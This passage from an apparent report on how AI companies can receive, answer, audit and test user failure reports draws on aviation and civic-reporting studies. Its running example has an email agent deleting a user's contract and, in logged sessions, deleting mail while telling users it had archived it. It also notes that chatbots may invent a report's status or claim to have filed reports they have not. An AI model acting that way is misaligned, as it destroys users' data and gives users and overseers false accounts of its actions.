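The first two arguments fit the email agent well. The email company trained no model, so a law about training costs doesn't cover it, yet its agent took 313 actions after one message and had permission to delete mail. The developer might never learn of the loss unless the email company reported it. The third argument is a good reason to keep traces where the model cannot edit them. The fifth also seems right, though a company whose lawyers fear what a report might reveal won't send one just because the form is easy to fill in.

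Wider reporting duties would take a lot of staff time. If 2,000 deployers each sent 50 reports a year and officials spent an hour reading each one, the reading alone would take 100,000 hours a year, the work of about 60 full-time officials. The burden on companies may be larger. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* describes an extensive template, short deadlines and fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover. A&O Shearman warns of "reporting fatigue" where several laws require separate reports of the same event.

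Heavy fines may also lead to unnecessary reports, because a cautious company will report anything that might qualify. Officials would then have the same trouble finding urgent cases as a company with 10,000 reports a week. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because a useful report may contain a user's private conversation, a deployer's prompt, or instructions for repeating an attack, and each additional office that holds a copy could leak it. California exempts these reports from its public records law. The exemption protects their contents but also keeps other developers from learning from them.

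Some of these objections weaken if companies still have to report individual cases only when the harm is grave, whatever the size of the model, and report less serious failures only as periodic totals. The email company would then report within days that an agent had permanently erased a hospital's records, and include the lost contract in a yearly count of wrongful deletions. Officials would still depend on companies to count honestly, and Matias and Zhang are right that there is no agreement yet on what to count.

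## Answering reporters and testing the channel

Many people who report a failure never learn whether anyone read the report. In the comments on the open-source survey, seven reporters complained about this, and one wanted to know that a report was "at least being read by someone". Zimmermann and colleagues found that developers stay silent because they have too many reports, and one developer wrote that users do not understand how many there are. The team suggested having the tracker notify reporters when a developer first opens a report and when work on it begins.

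### What to send, and when

Four messages are enough for most reports. These would suit the email user, who reported the lost contract on Thursday, October 8.

| Sent | Message |
|---|---|
| Thursday 08:40, automatically | "Case 20418. We have your report and the attachments you approved. A person will read it today." |
| Thursday 09:30, when the status changes | "We have restored all 312 messages, including your contract. We are now looking for the cause." |
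| Thursday 15:00, because one detail is missing | "Apart from the contract, was anything else in that group not a newsletter?" |
| Thursday, October 15, with the outcome | "An instruction to save storage space made the agent more likely to delete mail, so we removed it. Our tests still show occasional deletions, so the agent now asks you first. We are still finding out why it chose your contract." |

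A report's status should come from the tracker, because a chatbot may invent one. If staff cannot read a report the day it arrives, the receipt should give a realistic time by which they will.

Each question to a reporter should be about one fact that only the reporter knows. LWN reports Stenberg's complaint that when curl's maintainers questioned people about AI-written reports, a chatbot wrote the replies and the reporter only passed them on. A chatbot could write a fluent answer to "Can you tell us more?", but only the user would know which messages they had wanted to keep.

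Staff should give reporters a reason for the outcome even when the company changes nothing. If staff could not reproduce the failure, they should say how many runs they tried and what new evidence would reopen the case. If the system behaved as intended, they should link to the policy and explain how to object to it. Staff can write one outcome for a whole cluster of reports and have software send it to every reporter in the cluster, so the work grows with the number of faults rather than the number of reports.

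Anthropic's account of the three Claude Code faults is a good public version of this, because it gives reasons and dates for each change. Anthropic also opened an account on X to explain product decisions, and promised to post the same updates on GitHub. But a particular user can't learn from a public post whether one of the faults caused their problem.

### Whether replies lead to more reports

The best evidence on answering reporters comes from city services. Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, analysed 399,364 reports to FixMyStreet, a British website for potholes, broken street lights and similar problems. They estimate that 18.2% of first-time reporters filed again within a year if someone else marked their problem as fixed within 35 days, compared with 11.6% otherwise. The effect on the total number of later reports was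 smaller. The study is observational, and councils may respond better to people who would have reported again anyway.

Buntaine, Nielson and Skaggs (2019), in *Escaping the Disengagement Dilemma*, ran a randomised experiment in Kampala, Uganda, where residents reported rubbish collection problems by text message. In some zones, the city acted on the reports each week, and reporters received messages and a phone call explaining how it had used their reports. In the others, reporters got no reply, and the city received their reports only after the study.

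Among people recruited about eight months earlier, 17.5% sent at least one usable report when they received no replies, and about 27% did when they received replies. The average number of usable reports was 79% higher with replies. Among new recruits, replies did not clearly increase the number of usable reports, and they led to more low-quality ones. Replies therefore seem to keep people reporting, but these results give no evidence that people learn from the replies to write better reports.

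Repairs can also encourage other people to report faults. *Broken Cities* (Trucco, 2017) found in an experiment in Buenos Aires that when the city repaired pavements after complaints, other citizens became more likely to complain. This is a reason to publish corrections as well as write to the people who reported the faults.

None of these studies separates the effect of a reply from that of a repair, so a company that sends friendly messages but corrects nothing shouldn't expect the same results. A company could test the effect of its messages by telling a random half of reporters what happened with their reports, then comparing how many in each half report again and how complete their new reports are.

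### Rewards and reputation

Cash rewards attract people motivated by money, which is useful if their evidence is easy to check. Mozilla paid $500 and a T-shirt for each critical security bug. curl paid about $500 for a minor security flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. According to *curl bug-bounty stats*, the programme had by then received 477 reports, of which 73 described real vulnerabilities, and had paid out $84,260. It later drew so many invented reports that curl ended the payments.

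Payment is riskier for most failures of AI systems, because someone can coax a chatbot into an awful answer and then report it. A company could still pay for a security flaw that its own staff can reproduce. It could reward ordinary reports afterwards, based on their quality, as Eclipse did in a 2006 contest. Developers marked excellent reports with the keyword "greatbug", and both the reporter and the person who had triaged the report got a shirt and a chance to win an iPod or a mountain bike. Filing a report wasn't enough to earn the reward, so the contest gave people little reason to send in junk.

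The evidence on public recognition is mixed. In Kampala, asking community leaders to announce the reporters' names at a meeting had no clear effect, though many leaders never made the announcement. Buntaine and colleagues cite another study in which a symbolic badge raised the retention of Wikipedia editors by 20% over a year. People who complain to a chatbot company usually lack the kind of community that sees a Wikipedia editor's badge.

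Developers already judge reporters informally by reputation. One told Zimmermann and colleagues that developers pay more attention to a vague report from a well-known reporter than to one from a stranger, and spend longer trying to reproduce the problem. The team recommended showing reputation in user profiles and cited a study that measured it as the share of a person's reported problems that developers had fixed.

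Such a score would be a poor guide to most users of a consumer product. On FixMyStreet the median user filed one report, while the busiest filed 2,108. A first-time reporter has no score, even if the failure has just cost them their savings. The score also penalises people who report rare failures that staff can't reproduce, people who write in a language staff don't read, and people who object to a policy the company won't change. Stenberg's list of what curl wants from a reporting system includes limits on how often someone can report and how new their account can be. These would stop some spam, but an account-age limit would also stop a new user with an urgent problem. A company can use reputation to spot spam or to offer regular reporters a technical form, but should not use it to decide how soon to read a report of danger.

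### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how this led to a national reporting system, which opened in April 1976 and has since received over 2.3 million reports.

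The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, helps to fund the system but does not receive the reports. NASA does, because the FAA expected people to report more freely to an organisation that could not punish them. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out the protection they get. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it waives the fine or suspension if all of these conditions hold:

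- The violation was not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the pilot was unqualified.
- The FAA has found no other violation by that person in the past five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of the date they should have known about it.

NASA passes reports about crimes and accidents to the authorities with names included. It removes identifying details from all other reports. The FAA states that nobody has breached this confidentiality under NASA's management.

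NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts, drawn from experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, screen it within five working days, and they may phone the reporter to clarify something. NASA combines reports about the same event into one record. It then sends back the part of the form with the reporter's name and a time stamp, which serves as a receipt and as proof for the FAA. NASA keeps no copy of this part and destroys the original report. This protects reporters very well, but NASA can no longer write to tell them the outcome.

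Reporters can learn about results from NASA's newsletter and its public database, though the pilots' association AOPA said in 2018 that only about 7% of reports reach the database. NASA can't fix hazards itself, so when a report reveals one, it alerts whoever can. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. Los Angeles airport answered one alert by promising to enlarge and move a painted X that crews might miss in bad weather. Another alert concerned a suspected problem with a procedure, but the recipient rejected that explanation and blamed a controller's wrong instruction.

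### What carries over to consumer AI

An AI company can copy the practices of sending a receipt, having someone who knows the subject make a follow-up call, merging reports, and publishing alerts with replies. Alerts would be especially useful to deployers, which may not otherwise hear about a fault in a model they all use.

Confidential reporting requires a different design, because engineers need the session to reproduce a failure and the reporter should hear the outcome. Support staff could keep the reporter's name and contact details while engineers see only a case number and a redacted trace of the session.

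Most users have done nothing wrong, so protection from penalty matters less to them. But some discover a serious failure while breaking the usage policy and may fear losing their account if they report it. A company could promise not to suspend anyone for an accidental breach that they report promptly, with exceptions like the FAA's for crimes and deliberate harm.

Other features depend on trained reporters. At least 92% of the reports in February 2026 came from pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers. They know what should have happened, share a vocabulary with the analysts and often have a licence to protect. A chatbot user may not realise that a confident answer was wrong. Five working days is also far too slow for a report that someone is in danger.

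Independence is the hardest feature to copy, because an outside body would lack the traces and the list of recent changes. A company that runs its own channel can at least have people outside the product team audit it and publish what they find.

### Six measures and how to game them

| Measure | Formula | An easy way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of key fields | Key fields filled in ÷ (reports × key fields per report) | Make every field compulsory, so that people guess |
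| Share reproduced | Reports whose failure recurred ÷ reports that staff tried to reproduce | Try only the easy ones |
| Share needing a follow-up question | Reports on which staff had to ask something ÷ reports they assessed | Close unclear reports without asking |
| Median time to first human decision | Middle value of (time of decision − time of arrival) | Count a click as a decision, or leave out reports still waiting |
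| Share leading to a correction | Reports linked to a confirmed correction ÷ valid reports at least 90 days old | Call more reports invalid, or skip the check that the correction works |
| Share wrongly closed | Wrongly closed reports found on audit ÷ closed reports audited | Let staff audit their own decisions |

Leaving out reports that are still waiting for a decision can make the median wait look much shorter. If staff decide 40 of 100 reports within an hour and the other 60 have waited over a week, the median wait is under an hour for the decided reports but over a week for all 100. The company should also track the slowest 5%, because a few people may have waited a month even when the median is short.

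"Corrected" also needs a definition. Sjoberg and colleagues warn that "fixed" on FixMyStreet means only that somebody marked the problem as fixed. Staff should count an AI failure as corrected only after enough reruns without the failure.

Cutting the number of reports improves most of these figures. Suppose a company gets 800 reports a month from ordinary users and 200 from programmers, then moves the button to a developer menu that only the programmers find:

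| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 1,000 | 200 |
| Completeness | 58% | 90% |
| Reproduced | 28% | 60% |
| Needing a question | 42% | 10% |
| Leading to a correction | 13% | 25% |

Every percentage has improved, but the number of reports that lead to a correction has fallen from 130 to 50. The company should therefore show the percentages alongside the number of reports per million sessions and the number of faults corrected.

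The audit should use a random sample of closed reports and a reviewer who did not handle them. If the reviewer finds 6 wrong closures among 200, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a plausible range of about 1.1% to 6.4%. At 5,000 closures a month, that is about 55 to 320 wrongly closed reports. Closures marked "duplicate" or "could not reproduce" should have their own, larger sample. Developers can also rate the quality of incoming reports from 1 to 5, as they did for Zimmermann and colleagues, who hid whether a report was a duplicate so that it would not influence the rating.

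### Filing test reports

The audit covers only reports that staff have closed. A company can find out what happens to the rest by filing realistic reports of failures whose cause it already knows, much as Anthropic tested its code-review tool on the caching bug.

The testers should choose known faults that are still in the product, because staff who investigate a fault that has been fixed will correctly find nothing. They should produce each failure in a test account so that the trace is real, and write the reports as users do, sometimes badly and in several languages. Only a few managers should know which reports are tests. Those managers need to stop each test before anyone calls an ambulance or changes a live system. Afterwards, they need to remove the test from the statistics and tell the staff about it.

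Suppose the testers file 40 reports:

| Stage | Reports remaining | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 40 | |
| Tester got a receipt | 38 | 95% |
| A person read it | 34 | 89% |
| Staff recognised a failure | 27 | 79% |
| Staff put it in the right cluster | 22 | 81% |
| It reached the right owner | 18 | 82% |

No single stage looks disastrous, but only 45% of the reports reached someone who could act. With 40 tests, the true figure could be anywhere from about 29% to 62%, so a rise to 50% next quarter would be weak evidence of improvement. Comparing different kinds of report is more useful. If 14 of the 20 reports with a trace arrived but only 4 of the 20 without one did, the company should first improve how staff handle reports from people who have no session to attach.

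### Estimating what the channel misses

Test reports can't show how many real failures go unreported. To measure that, a company needs failures it found in other ways, such as by searching logs, sampling sessions or running its own tests.

Suppose a log search finds 12,000 sessions in which the email agent deleted mail and said it had archived it. Staff match the session identifiers against the reports and find 24 matches, so the channel caught 0.2% of these failures. They can then look for groups of users who are underrepresented in the reports. If 3,000 of the sessions were in the phone app, about 6 of the 24 reports should have come from there. If only one did, which would happen by chance less than 1 time in 100, someone should check whether phone users can find the button.

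The same comparison works for faults. Say that in one quarter users' reports reveal 60 faults and the company's own methods reveal 45, with 15 on both lists. The channel caught 15 of the 45, or a third. If it also caught a third of all faults, the total is

60 ÷ (15/45) = 180.

The two lists together contain 60 + 45 − 15 = 90 faults, so about 90 of the estimated 180 have not been found. The estimate assumes that appearing on one list makes a fault neither more nor less likely to appear on the other. But obvious faults tend to appear on both, which makes the estimate too low. If the company's tests mostly cover things users can't see, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. The 180 is therefore best treated as a rough guide. The 30 faults that users did not report are worth reading through, since they may show what the form or the product makes hard to notice.

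### Where to start with only a thumbs-down button

1. Attach a session identifier, the time and the versions to every thumbs-down, and keep the logs long enough to use them. Add the two questions from the form's first screen, and ask for consent to read the session.
2. Name someone to read reports of danger every day, with a deputy, and a default owner for everything unclear. Do this before inviting more reports.
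3. Send receipts from the tracker, and stop the chatbot from claiming to have filed anything it has not.
4. Read the first 200 reports by hand with the engineers who will have to use them. Their questions will show which fields to add.
5. Set up replays with stand-in tools, and record the number of runs for each attempt.
6. Agree on owners for each part of the system, including a contact at the model's developer if another company supplies the model.
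7. Link similar reports without closing them, and send an outcome to everyone in a cluster.
8. File 20 test reports and audit 100 closed ones. Correct the worst stage before buying or building anything to automate triage.
9. Make the button easier to find, add a form for people without an account, and compare the reports with a log search every quarter.
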